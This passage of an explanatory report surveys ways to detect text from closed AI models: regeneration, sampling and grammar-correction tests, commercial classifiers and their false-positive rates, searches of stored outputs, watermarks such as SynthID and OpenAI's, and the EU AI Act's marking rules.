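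The newest generators in the kNNProxy experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from early 2025. If later models write differently enough from these, a tester will need new samples. Adding samples to an index takes less work than retraining a stand-in model, but the tester must first notice that the old samples no longer work.

### Regenerating the second half of a text

Some tests need only text from the generator, not its probabilities. DNA-GPT, a test from 2023, cuts a passage in two and asks the suspected model to continue the first half about ten times. It then measures how many *n-grams*, or runs of *n* consecutive words, the new endings share with the original ending.

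Suppose an article about two libraries ends with "because of falling visitor numbers and rising repair costs". If the suspected model wrote the article, several of the new endings it generates may also contain "because of falling visitor numbers". A journalist's ending is less likely to share such a long phrase with the model's new endings. The method uses these repeated phrases as a rough substitute for high probability.

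DNA-GPT assumes the tester knows which model generated the text. With GPT-3.5 writing the continuations, Bao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.84 on ChatGPT's text, but 0.77 on GPT-4's and 0.71 on Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The average over five closed generators was 0.79, and it fell to 0.69 when GPT-Neo wrote the continuations. DNA-GPT also has a version that compares log-probabilities, so results published under its name don't always come from the text-only test.

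The amount of overlap depends on the kind of writing as well as the author. DNA-GPT had an AUROC of 0.93 when tested separately on ChatGPT's news, stories and biomedical answers. It classified 87% of texts correctly when each kind had its own best threshold, but 72% with one threshold for all three. A technical question may leave a writer fewer ways to continue than a story does, so the same overlap would not be equally strong evidence of machine authorship in both.

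Generating ten continuations also takes more time and money than scoring a text once. Bao and colleagues needed 1,911 seconds to run DNA-GPT on their three datasets and 462 seconds to run Glimpse, and they estimate that DNA-GPT costs about ten times as much.

### Estimating probabilities by repeated sampling

A tester can also estimate a word's probability by sampling. They give the generator the passage up to that word, ask for the next word many times, and count how often it produces the same one. If "tree" appears in 76 of 100 samples, its probability is about 76%.

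Likely words are easy to estimate this way, but unlikely ones may never appear in the samples, which leaves them without a usable log-probability. In the proverb, "fall" has a probability of 2.7%, so it should appear about three times in 100 samples, but there is a 6% chance that it won't appear at all. The word "apple" has a probability of one in 54,000, so it would appear about once in 54,000 samples on average.

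At 100 samples per position, a 200-token passage needs 20,000 samples. At OpenAI's listed price for GPT-6 Luna, the input would cost about 20 cents, and the generated tokens would cost extra. DetectGPT would need another 20,000 samples for each of its 100 rewrites, or about two million in total. Shi, Sheng and colleagues' *Ten Words Only Still Help* (2024) proposes using a stand-in model to guide the sampling, so that sampling at about ten words is enough. That would reduce the 20,000 samples for the original passage to 1,000.

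Sampling works even if a service returns no log-probabilities, but the tester has to know which model to sample and get it to continue the text instead of replying to it. The tester also lacks the student's prompt.

### Correcting and rewriting

GECScore needs neither access to the generator nor a guess about which model it was. Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Who Wrote This? The Key to Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Text Detection Is GECScore*, based on the observation that people make more grammatical errors than language models do. A model corrects a passage's grammar, and the score measures how similar the corrected version is to the original. In their experiments, human texts typically needed 10 to 30 edits, while machine texts needed fewer than 10, often close to none.

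ROUGE-2 measures the change by comparing the pairs of neighbouring words in the two versions. The sentence "Each of the two libraries were losing visitors last year" has nine such pairs. Correcting "were" to "was" changes two of them, so the two versions share 78% of their pairs. An error-free sentence would share 100%, so a high score suggests that a machine wrote the text.

Each passage requires one request to the correcting model, GPT-4o mini in the main experiments. The researchers used texts of at least 300 words and compared GECScore with Fast-DetectGPT, which used GPT-Neo as its stand-in:

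| Generator | GECScore, news | Fast-DetectGPT, news | GECScore, stories | Fast-DetectGPT, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The correcting model can also be an open one. With CoEdIT-L, a smaller model for editing text, GECScore's AUROC averaged 0.95 on news and 0.98 on stories across these four generators and Llama 3. It was lower on GPT-4o's news articles, at 0.90.

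An older test, Revise-Detect, asks ChatGPT for a general revision of a passage and assumes that ChatGPT will change machine text less than human text. Wu and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.95 on GPT-3.5's news and 0.99 on its stories, but 0.81 and 0.59 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Revise-Detect doesn't formally require a known generator, but this pattern would make sense if ChatGPT makes fewer changes mainly to writing like its own. Asking for corrections measures a property that depends less on which model does the rewriting.

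GECScore still needs a set of sample texts to choose its threshold. With a threshold chosen on stories and applied to news, it classified 94% of texts correctly, compared with 66% for Fast-DetectGPT. (The paper reports these figures as AUROC, but they depend on a fixed threshold, so they amount to accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine texts.) A threshold chosen on Claude's text and applied to GPT-3.5's gave similar accuracy, 96%.

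The main weakness is that anyone can change the number of errors in a text. A student could ask a chatbot to include a few mistakes, or add them by hand. Wu and colleagues consider this impractical because it makes the text worse, but a student might accept a slightly worse essay. An honest student who uses a grammar checker, meanwhile, removes the evidence that a person wrote the essay. Wu and colleagues exclude human texts that a language model has corrected, on the grounds that they are no longer strictly human-written, but such texts are common in classrooms.

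GECScore should also wrongly flag different people than perplexity tests do. A correction test would tend to clear the second-language writers whom those tests have wrongly flagged, because their writing contains errors. It would be more likely to flag people who write carefully and proofread, or whose work is professionally edited.

### What each method needs

The accuracy figures below come from different texts and generators, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The request counts include only requests sent to a closed model for each passage, after any preparation.

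| Method | What the tester needs | Must know the generator? | Requests per passage | Reported AUROC on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse with Fast-DetectGPT | A closed model that returns log-probabilities for supplied text and for a few top tokens | No | 1 | 0.954, five generators |
| DALD with Fast-DetectGPT | About 5,000 samples of a closed model's text, and hardware to train an open model | Helpful, apparently not essential | 0 | 0.98 to 0.998 on GPT-4; 0.923 over eight generators in Wong and colleagues' test |
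| kNNProxy with Binoculars | A large collection of a closed model's text, and two open models | Helpful, apparently not essential | 0 | 0.990, eight generators |
| SurpMark | At least 100 reference texts, some human and some machine, and one open model | Its references came from the generator | 0 | 0.78, three generators |
| DNA-GPT | Text from the suspected model | Yes | 10 | 0.79, five generators |
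| Repeated sampling | Text from the suspected model | Yes | About 1,000 to 20,000 | None for the basic method |
| Revise-Detect | A model that revises text | No, but it did best on GPT-3.5's text | 1 | 0.83, four generators |
| GECScore | A model that corrects grammar | No | 1, or 0 with an open model | 0.985, four generators |

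## What do people checking text from closed models use in practice?

Many schools, publishers and platforms use commercial detectors that rely on a trained classifier. The classifier needs only the text, not the generator's probabilities, so people can use it without knowing which model or prompt produced the text. Turnitin (2024), whose software checks student work at about 16,000 institutions, reports that its detector had processed more than 250 million papers by June 2024. The publishing platform Substack uses a newer detector, Pangram, according to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026).

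Some researchers run a zero-shot test alongside a commercial detector. Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff used both GPTZero's detector and Binoculars, a zero-shot test, on 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. According to GPTZero, which quotes their study, they found that as many as 5% contained significant machine-written content.

### Why detection companies train classifiers

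GPTZero launched in January 2023 and originally relied partly on perplexity, which had to be computed with a stand-in model for ChatGPT's text. It also used *burstiness*, a measure of how much the sentences in a text vary. A 2023 paper by its founders, cited in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), has "zero-shot and supervised methods" in its title.

By 2026, GPTZero's detector was a neural network trained on labelled texts. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) say in *GPTZero* that they chose this design because it does better than zero-shot tests on texts like those in its training data. Perplexity may still play some part. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) describes GPTZero as a trained detector that uses perplexity and burstiness, and GPTZero's website lists both among the most common signs that detectors look for.

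Turnitin has used trained models since it launched its detector in April 2023. The company explains in its white paper that perplexity and burstiness are useful but miss many subtler patterns, which a neural network can learn from examples.

In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Pangram's founders, Emi and Spero (2024), point out that perplexity tests wrongly flag famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence. They also argue that a weak stand-in model's probabilities are a poor guide to text from a stronger model such as GPT-4. They tried DetectGPT with OPT-125M, the best stand-in in Mireshghallah and colleagues' experiments, but it performed so poorly that they left DetectGPT out of most of their comparisons.

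### How the classifiers work

Turnitin's detector divides a paper into overlapping windows of about five to ten sentences, each starting one sentence after the previous one. A classifier gives every window a score between 0 and 1, and each sentence gets a weighted average of the scores of the windows that contain it. If more than 20% of the sentences score above a threshold, Turnitin labels the paper as AI-generated. It doesn't process papers of fewer than 300 words.

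GPTZero's classifier labels each document as human, AI or mixed, and also scores each sentence. Adam and colleagues explain that without the mixed class, a score of 50% could mean either that a machine certainly wrote half of the document or that a human and a machine are equally likely to have written all of it.

GPTZero classifies human writing that a language model has polished as a subclass of AI text. An essay that a student wrote and asked a chatbot to correct for grammar would therefore count as AI, although the report can show that the text was only polished. In the company's test on 4,631 polished texts, the detector labelled 90% correctly, 5% as ordinary AI text and 4% as human.

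Pangram's training method is designed to reduce false accusations. Emi and Spero started with about 28 million human documents and trained a first classifier on some of them, along with machine-written counterparts on the same subjects. They then ran that classifier on the remaining human documents, added the ones it wrongly flagged to the training set with new machine-written counterparts, and retrained it. Adding more documents at random improves the classifier very little, because most are easy to classify.

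### What a classifier needs instead of access

A classifier needs samples of machine-written text, which a company can buy from closed services. GPTZero generates some of its training texts with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its training collection contains about 28 million human and machine documents, more than half of them news articles.

The samples become outdated as generators change. Turnitin's first model mainly recognised GPT-3.5's writing. It caught 99% of Llama 2's texts but only 40% of GPT-4's. The next version, from December 2023, caught 77% of GPT-4's. Turnitin still trained it mostly on GPT-3.5's writing, and attributes the improvement to machine texts that paraphrasing tools had reworded.

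Turnitin keeps updating its detector. Its release notes, *AI writing detection model*, list new versions for English in October 2025 and February 2026 and for Spanish in May 2026. Existing reports keep their scores unless someone resubmits the paper. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned staff that scores might therefore change between a student's draft and the final version.

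A detector doesn't always need retraining to catch text from a new generator. Emi and Spero report that Pangram caught at least 99.6% of texts from each of seven open models absent from its training data. Turnitin said in an August 2025 announcement, *You've asked and we've listened*, that it could detect text from GPT-5 without having trained on it specifically. These are the companies' own claims, but they fit the finding that an open stand-in model adapted to GPT-4's text also works on Claude's.

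Unfamiliar kinds of writing can also cause errors. Emi and Spero trained a version of Pangram without any emails and tested it on emails from the energy company Enron. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of them as machine-written. After they added most of the Enron emails to the training data, the detector made no errors on 1,000 held-out emails. Leaving out a whole kind of writing reduced accuracy only slightly here, much less than for the GPT-2 detectors that failed on German news.

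### Zero-shot and trained detectors on the same texts

In 2023, a zero-shot detector using a stand-in for the generator could still do better than a commercial detector. Bao and colleagues tested Fast-DetectGPT, with GPT-Neo as the scoring model, against GPTZero on news, stories and biomedical answers. Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.96 on ChatGPT's text, compared with 0.93 for GPTZero, and 0.91 on GPT-4's text, compared with 0.89. GPTZero was better on news but worse on stories.

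Adam and colleagues' tests suggest that commercial detectors now perform far better than zero-shot ones. For each of five kinds of writing, they used 1,000 human texts and 1,000 by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. The table shows the share of machine texts each detector caught. The thresholds for the two zero-shot tests allowed a 1% false positive rate, while the commercial detectors used their own thresholds.

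| Kind of text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Originality | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 33% | 42% | 99% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Creative writing | 22% | 22% | 92% | 96% | 97% |
| Scientific abstracts | 4% | 0% | 95% | 87% | 99% |
| Reviews of research papers | 3% | 2% | 95% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Product reviews | 0.1% | 1% | 83% | 89% | 98% |

The published accuracy figures for three commercial detectors imply that GPTZero and Pangram each wrongly flagged at most about 0.4% of any one kind of human text, and Originality at most about 2%.

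GPTZero's staff designed this test, so it may favour their product. But such a bias can't explain why two competitors' detectors also did so much better than the zero-shot tests. The paper's appendix describes different test data from the main text, such as abstracts by older Mistral models, so it is not entirely clear which generators the figures cover.

Adam and colleagues attribute the zero-shot tests' poor results to old stand-in models that don't match the closed generators. For Binoculars, they used a pair of Llama 2 models from 2023. A newer stand-in or a newer test might have done better. The comparison also doesn't show how the tests would perform with the generators' own probabilities.

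A smaller academic comparison, *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf, 2025), found little difference between the two approaches. It compared a classifier trained on 10,000 documents, with machine texts from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with a version of DetectGPT that used GPT-2 as its stand-in. The classifier wrongly flagged 8.9% of human scientific articles, and the DetectGPT version 9.8%. On GPT-4's text, their accuracy was 87.5% and 85.4%. The paper is a weak source because, among other errors, it credits DetectLLM to the wrong researchers. Still, its result would make sense if the commercial detectors owe much of their lead to training on millions of documents.

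### An independent test of commercial detectors

The most detailed independent figures come from two economists at the University of Chicago. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. Four models wrote passages of similar length and content. The fourth detector in the test was an open classifier trained on GPT-2's output. This table shows the error rates when every detector used a threshold of 0.5 for all kinds of writing:

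| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality | 0.1% | 16% | 37% | 19% | 2.7% |
| GPT-2 classifier | 95% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The GPT-2 classifier missed few machine-written texts only because it flagged nearly every text. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, depending on the generator and the kind of writing, so without retraining, a classifier can be as unreliable as a zero-shot test that uses a poor stand-in for the generator.

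With a single threshold of 0.5, Originality missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages. Jabarian and Imas also chose the best threshold for each kind of writing, which for Originality ranged from 0.003 for novels to 0.72 for résumés. With these thresholds, it missed at most 4.4% of Claude Opus 4's passages in any kind of writing. But they chose the thresholds on the same passages they then tested, which a school can't do because it doesn't know which of its students' essays are machine-written.

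Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages as machine-written, but a detector with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.15% would still have a reasonable chance of getting the same result. The passages came from public collections, including Amazon and Yelp reviews, and none were student essays. Emi and Spero think other companies probably train on common public datasets, so some detectors may have already seen some of these passages.

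*Humanizers* are tools that rewrite machine text to avoid detection. When Jabarian and Imas ran machine passages through one of them, StealthGPT, GPTZero missed about half or more of the passages in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. In GPTZero's own later test, on 1,000 texts altered by paraphrasing methods and nine humanizers, GPTZero caught 93.5%, Originality 57% and Pangram 50%. GPTZero had trained on samples from what appears to be the same list of humanizers, which probably explains much of its lead. How well a detector catches disguised text seems to depend heavily on which tools its makers trained it against.

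Two accurate detectors can disagree about real articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that Pangram had flagged and 500 that Pangram had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the flagged articles human and flagged 10 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled human. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, so we can't tell from this comparison which detector was right. But an editor's decision to question a reporter may depend on which detector the newspaper bought.

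### Non-native writers

The seven detectors in the 2023 experiment wrongly flagged many of the 91 essays by non-native speakers, probably because the essays had low perplexity.

Detection companies have since disputed that this bias still exists. In October 2023, GPTZero called it "an outdated narrative" in a reply published with an updated model. Emi and Spero ran that model on the same 91 essays. It flagged 7.7% of them, or 1.1% if the label "possible AI content" doesn't count as a flag. Pangram, which had not been trained on these essays, flagged none.

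Ninety-one essays are too few to establish a low error rate, because a detector that wrongly flags 3% of such essays would have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 91. But the companies also found low rates in their own larger tests. Pangram flagged none of 3,907 essays by school students learning English and about five (0.09%) of 5,600 essays by undergraduates in Asia. On about 9,000 documents, Turnitin's second model wrongly flagged 0.86% of those by English learners and 0.87% of those by native speakers.

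A trained classifier can learn not to treat simple English as a sign of machine writing if enough of its human examples are written that way. Turnitin says it included second-language learners in its training data. Bao and colleagues warn that Fast-DetectGPT may wrongly flag more non-native writers, and suggest replacing its scoring model with one trained on more varied text. The same change could make a plain perplexity test wrongly flag more learners, because a model that predicts their English better would give it even lower perplexity.

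The low false positive rates reported for current detectors come mostly from the companies that sell them, and they may not hold for every group of writers. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* notes that the version of Pangram released in May 2026 has a lower false positive rate on non-native English than earlier versions, so the earlier versions must have flagged some text by non-native writers as machine-written.

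### How many flags are wrong?

A false positive rate of 1% doesn't mean that 1% of flagged students are innocent. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many of the essays are machine-written. If a share $m$ of the essays is machine-written, and the detector catches a share $r$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the human ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-m)}{f(1-m) + rm}$$

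Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them machine-written. At Fast-DetectGPT's early rates on ChatGPT's stories, the strict threshold would catch 87% of the machine-written essays and wrongly flag 1% of the human-written ones. That makes 870 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so about 9% of all flags would be wrong. The lenient threshold would catch 98% but wrongly flag 10% of the human-written essays. That makes 980 correct flags and 900 wrong ones, so nearly half of all flags would be wrong.

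The next table uses the same 10,000 essays and adds rates from newer tests. Turnitin's rates come from its white paper, which reports that the detector caught 91% of documents written wholly or partly by machine and wrongly flagged 0.51% of about 720,000 student papers from before 2019. The GPTZero and Pangram rates come from Jabarian and Imas and are averaged over the four generators.

| Detector and test | Machine essays caught | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
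|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT, ChatGPT's stories, strict threshold | 870 | 90 | 9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, ChatGPT's stories, lenient threshold | 980 | 900 | 48% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, essays in GPTZero's 2026 test | 330 | 90 | 21% |
| Turnitin, 2024 | 912 | 46 | 5% |
| GPTZero, 2025 | 986 | 64 | 6% |
| Pangram, 2025 | 981 | 0 | 0% |

If fewer students use AI, a larger share of the flags is wrong. According to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023), 3.5% of the 38 million papers Turnitin checked in its detector's first weeks scored at least 80% AI-written. If 3.5% of the 10,000 essays were machine-written, 24% of Fast-DetectGPT's flags would be wrong at the strict threshold and 74% at the lenient one. The share of students who use AI has probably risen since then, but it can still be low in some classes, such as those that write their essays under supervision.

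A student's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with the number of essays they write. At a false positive rate of 1%, a student who writes 20 essays without AI has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose style resembles machine text in one essay is likely to write the next one in the same style. The false flags would then fall on fewer students, but some would be flagged repeatedly, and a teacher might mistake the repetition for stronger evidence.

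Turnitin tells its customers not to use a score as the only basis for action against a student. It has also stopped showing percentages between 1% and 19%, where false positives are more common. A teacher can also ask to see drafts or have the student explain the essay, and neither requires knowing which model might have written it.

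## Could the companies that run closed models do the checking?

A company that runs a closed model has the probabilities that outsiders lack, so it could use them to check texts itself. None of the large providers appears to offer such a check. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have turned instead to *watermarks*, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's choice of words. A detector with the right key can find a watermark without the model's probabilities.

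A company could offer outsiders any of these checks:

| Service | What outsiders learn from it | Main cost to the company | What a positive result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities for submitted text | The model's probability for every token | One pass through the model per text, or about 101 for DetectGPT | The model finds the text predictable |
| A single detection score | One number per text | One pass per text | The text fits the model better than typical alternatives would |
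| A yes-or-no answer | Whether the score is above a threshold | One pass per text | The same, but without the strength of the evidence |
| A search of stored outputs | Whether the model has produced similar text for someone | Storing and searching every output | The model has produced very similar text before |
| A watermark detector | Whether the text contains the pattern | Changing how the model picks words | The model chose many of the words |

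### Returning a score instead of probabilities

If companies returned log-probabilities for submitted text, anyone could run DetectGPT with the generator as the scoring model, as GPT-3's customers once could. Log-probabilities would also reveal the most about the model, which is probably one reason companies restrict them.

Bao and colleagues suggest a narrower service in their Fast-DetectGPT paper. The company would run the test on its own model and return only the final score. That score should be more accurate than one from a stand-in model. Scoring 10,000 essays of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $1 at the $0.10 per million input tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Luna, though a larger model would cost more.

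A single score still reveals something about the probabilities. Fast-DetectGPT's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ depend only on the text before each position, so changing a passage's last token leaves both unchanged. If someone submits the same passage $x$ with two different last tokens, $a$ and $b$, the scores differ by

$$\frac{\log p(a \mid x) - \log p(b \mid x)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 5.75, as in the earlier example of a 100-token passage, and the two versions score 3.0 and 2.6. Their log-probabilities then differ by 2.3, so the model gives the first ending about ten times the probability of the second. The company could hide most such differences by rounding scores to whole numbers.

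A yes-or-no answer would reveal even less, but a teacher could no longer tell a borderline essay from a clear case. The company would also choose the threshold, which determines the share of honest students wrongly flagged.

All three checks would lose accuracy because the company would normally score an essay without the student's prompt. A company that had kept the conversation could include the prompt, but finding the conversation would also mean finding the essay, so the check would be unnecessary.

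OpenAI offered a public detector in 2023, but it was a classifier trained on text by 34 language models and did not use the generator's probabilities. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) found that the detector caught only 40.5% of GPT-3.5's long answers at a false positive rate of 1%. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

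### Searching stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues propose that a company store everything its model writes and let people search the collection. In one version, a program converts each stored output into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{y}_i$, that represents its meaning. It converts the submitted text into $\mathbf{y}'$ in the same way and looks for the closest match:

$$\text{score} = \max_i \frac{\mathbf{y}' \cdot \mathbf{y}_i}{|\mathbf{y}'|\,|\mathbf{y}_i|}$$

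An exact copy of a stored output scores 1. The company flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more reworded outputs but also flags more human text that happens to be similar.

A simpler version that worked better finds the best match with BM25, a standard search-engine formula based on shared words, and then measures how many words the two texts have in common. Krishna and colleagues tested it on long answers that another language model had heavily reworded. At a false positive rate of 1%, the search detected 98% of GPT-2's reworded answers, compared with 8% for DetectGPT.

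That test used only 3,000 stored answers per model. In a larger test with 15 million stored texts, the search found 97% of reworded book-style passages and 80% of reworded Wikipedia-style passages, compared with 98% and 90% with one million stored texts. A larger collection contains more accidental matches with human writing, so the company has to raise the threshold. If the Wikipedia figure kept falling by ten percentage points with every fifteenfold increase, it would be about 60% at 3.4 billion texts. A service that produced ten million texts a day would produce that many in less than a year.

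The search also needs enough text to match. It found less than a quarter of reworded passages when given only 20 tokens, but its accuracy began to level off at about 50.

Companies could afford to store their models' outputs. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's outputs would take up 5 terabytes a month, about as much as a portable hard disk holds. A search on that scale took 130 seconds on a laptop.

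Unlike the statistical tests, a search doesn't become less accurate as models write more like people, because it only checks whether the text is in the collection. It also doesn't need the prompt. But *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that only the model's owner can run the search. Repeated rewording can also make a match fail, and nobody can build a complete collection for an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

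Privacy is probably the biggest obstacle. The company would have to keep every output, including private letters and answers to medical questions, and let strangers query the collection. Even a yes-or-no answer could reveal that someone had used the chatbot to write a particular letter.

A match also doesn't prove that the model was the original author. If a student asks a chatbot to correct the commas in an essay, the chatbot's reply contains nearly the whole essay. A later search for the essay would find that reply, even though the student wrote almost every word.

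### How a watermark avoids the access problem

A company adds a watermark while its model generates text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that, in its simplest version, uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half. The model then slightly favours green tokens. The split changes at every position, so readers don't notice a preference for particular words.

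To check a text, the detector uses the key to work out which tokens were green and counts them. Someone writing without the key should pick green tokens about half the time. If a text of $T$ tokens contains $G$ green ones, the number of standard deviations above that expectation is

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

With 130 green tokens out of 200, $z$ is 4.2. The chance of getting at least that many without the watermark is less than 1 in 50,000.

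Detecting the watermark requires the key, the text and the model's way of splitting text into tokens. It doesn't require the model's log-probabilities, parameters or prompt, so a company can run a detector, or give one to someone else, without giving anyone scoring access. Adding the watermark, however, requires control over how the model picks its words, which normally only the company that runs a closed model has.

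Watermarks should also avoid the bias of perplexity tests against plain writing. A person who doesn't have the key will choose words from the green half about as often in simple English as in elaborate English, as long as the detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

Anthropic uses a different version, described in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) and based on SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. This version leaves the model's preferences among words unchanged and replaces only the random numbers that settle close choices. For instance, after "The weather today was cold and", Claude might choose between "overcast" and "grey". Normally a random number decides, but with the watermark, the key and the preceding few words determine the choice. Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text on some of the answers from its chatbot Gemini and found no significant difference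 between users' ratings of answers with and without the watermark.

A watermark needs places where the model could plausibly pick more than one token. In the proverb about the apple and the tree, GPT-2 gives "'t" a probability of 99.9% after "doesn", so a watermark key can barely affect which token comes next. Factual statements, mathematics and computer code also leave few plausible alternatives, and short texts have few tokens in which to embed a watermark.

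How reliably OpenAI can detect its own watermark, textGrain, depends on the text's length, its subject and how much it has been edited. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures. With the false positive rate set to 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, and fell to 17% when a quarter of the words had changed. The higher rates are therefore best read as results for unedited text, and a teacher can't assume that an essay is unedited.

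A detected watermark shows that a model probably chose many of the words, but the ideas may still be the user's. Anthropic says a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. An essay that a student wrote in Spanish and had Claude translate would therefore test positive. Light proofreading by a model leaves little or no detectable watermark, but a search of stored outputs would find the whole proofread essay.

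### What the companies have released

Google was the first of the three to use a text watermark widely. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that Google has built SynthID into Gemini and released its text watermark as open-source software. Information Age (2026), the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that Google was using SynthID on most of its AI-generated text.

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. According to the help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it covers current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and many older ones. It applies worldwide, including when customers use Claude through other companies' cloud services. Text from some older models may lack the mark if a developer changes the sampling settings.

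OpenAI took longer. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had had a watermark and detector ready for about a year. The company was divided over releasing them, partly because some users said they would use ChatGPT less. Information Age instead attributes the delay to people being able to get around the watermark. Both reasons may have contributed.

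On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that it would start watermarking text. Rijo reports that the plan covered eligible text from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in the European Union over the following weeks. Developers anywhere can turn on the watermark for some models in the API, but it is off by default. So a student using ChatGPT outside the EU would normally get text without a watermark.

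### Who should be able to use the detectors?

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access to their text detectors. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. A university may therefore be able to get access, but an individual student probably can't. OpenAI's tools for checking images and audio are public, as the company explains in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

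OpenAI says it is keeping its text detector off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives. Restricting access to any detector also makes it harder to disguise machine-written text, because people can't use the detector to find out when they have succeeded. But it also prevents people from checking accusations against them. The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that only the provider with the key can run its test, so nobody else can confirm the result. A student accused on the basis of a watermark would therefore have to trust the company.

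The person checking also has to send the text to an AI company, which may be unacceptable for an unpublished manuscript or a confidential report. A company could avoid this by releasing software that runs on the user's computer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermarking method allows either a public detector or a private one behind an API. But a company can't limit how often people use software they have downloaded, and anyone who extracted the key could imitate the watermark.

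Even an accurate detector covers only one company's models. Suppose 1,000 of a school's long, unedited essays are machine-written, and half of those contain OpenAI's watermark. At a detection rate of 95%, OpenAI's detector would find 475 of the 500 watermarked essays and provide no useful evidence about the other 500.

The school could also send every essay to other companies' detectors, but the false positives would add up. If five detectors each had an independent false positive rate of 1%, at least one of them would flag 4.9% of human essays. That is about 440 of the 9,000 essays that students wrote themselves, compared with 90 for a single detector. The companies would have to set stricter thresholds for combined checks, which would then miss more machine text.

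### What EU law requires

The recent watermarks are largely a response to Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. The article requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. According to the European Commission, the methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account their cost and the type of content.

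The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

The code, published in June 2026, is a voluntary set of measures that companies can follow to show that they comply. It adds no legal duties of its own. Companies that don't sign it must show that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have agreed to follow it.

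The code combines digitally signed metadata with a further layer of marking, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Metadata is attached to a file, so it is lost when someone copies the text out of the file, whereas a watermark stays with the words. United Nations University notes that the code excludes texts of fewer than 200 tokens.

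Signatories of the code must provide a free way to check whether their own system generated something. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says this can be a public specification, software or an online service. But the law firm PLMJ reports that the code restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists because it is less reliable, which is consistent with the limited access that OpenAI and Anthropic offer.

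A draft of the code also included a measure similar to Krishna and colleagues' proposal. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the draft allowed providers to log outputs or store digital fingerprints of them when neither metadata nor watermarks were reliable, and gave text as an example of such a case.

Neither Article 50(2), as the Commission describes it, nor these accounts of the code call for access to a model's probabilities, so a company can comply without offering it. Access alone wouldn't be enough, because the text would still be unmarked.
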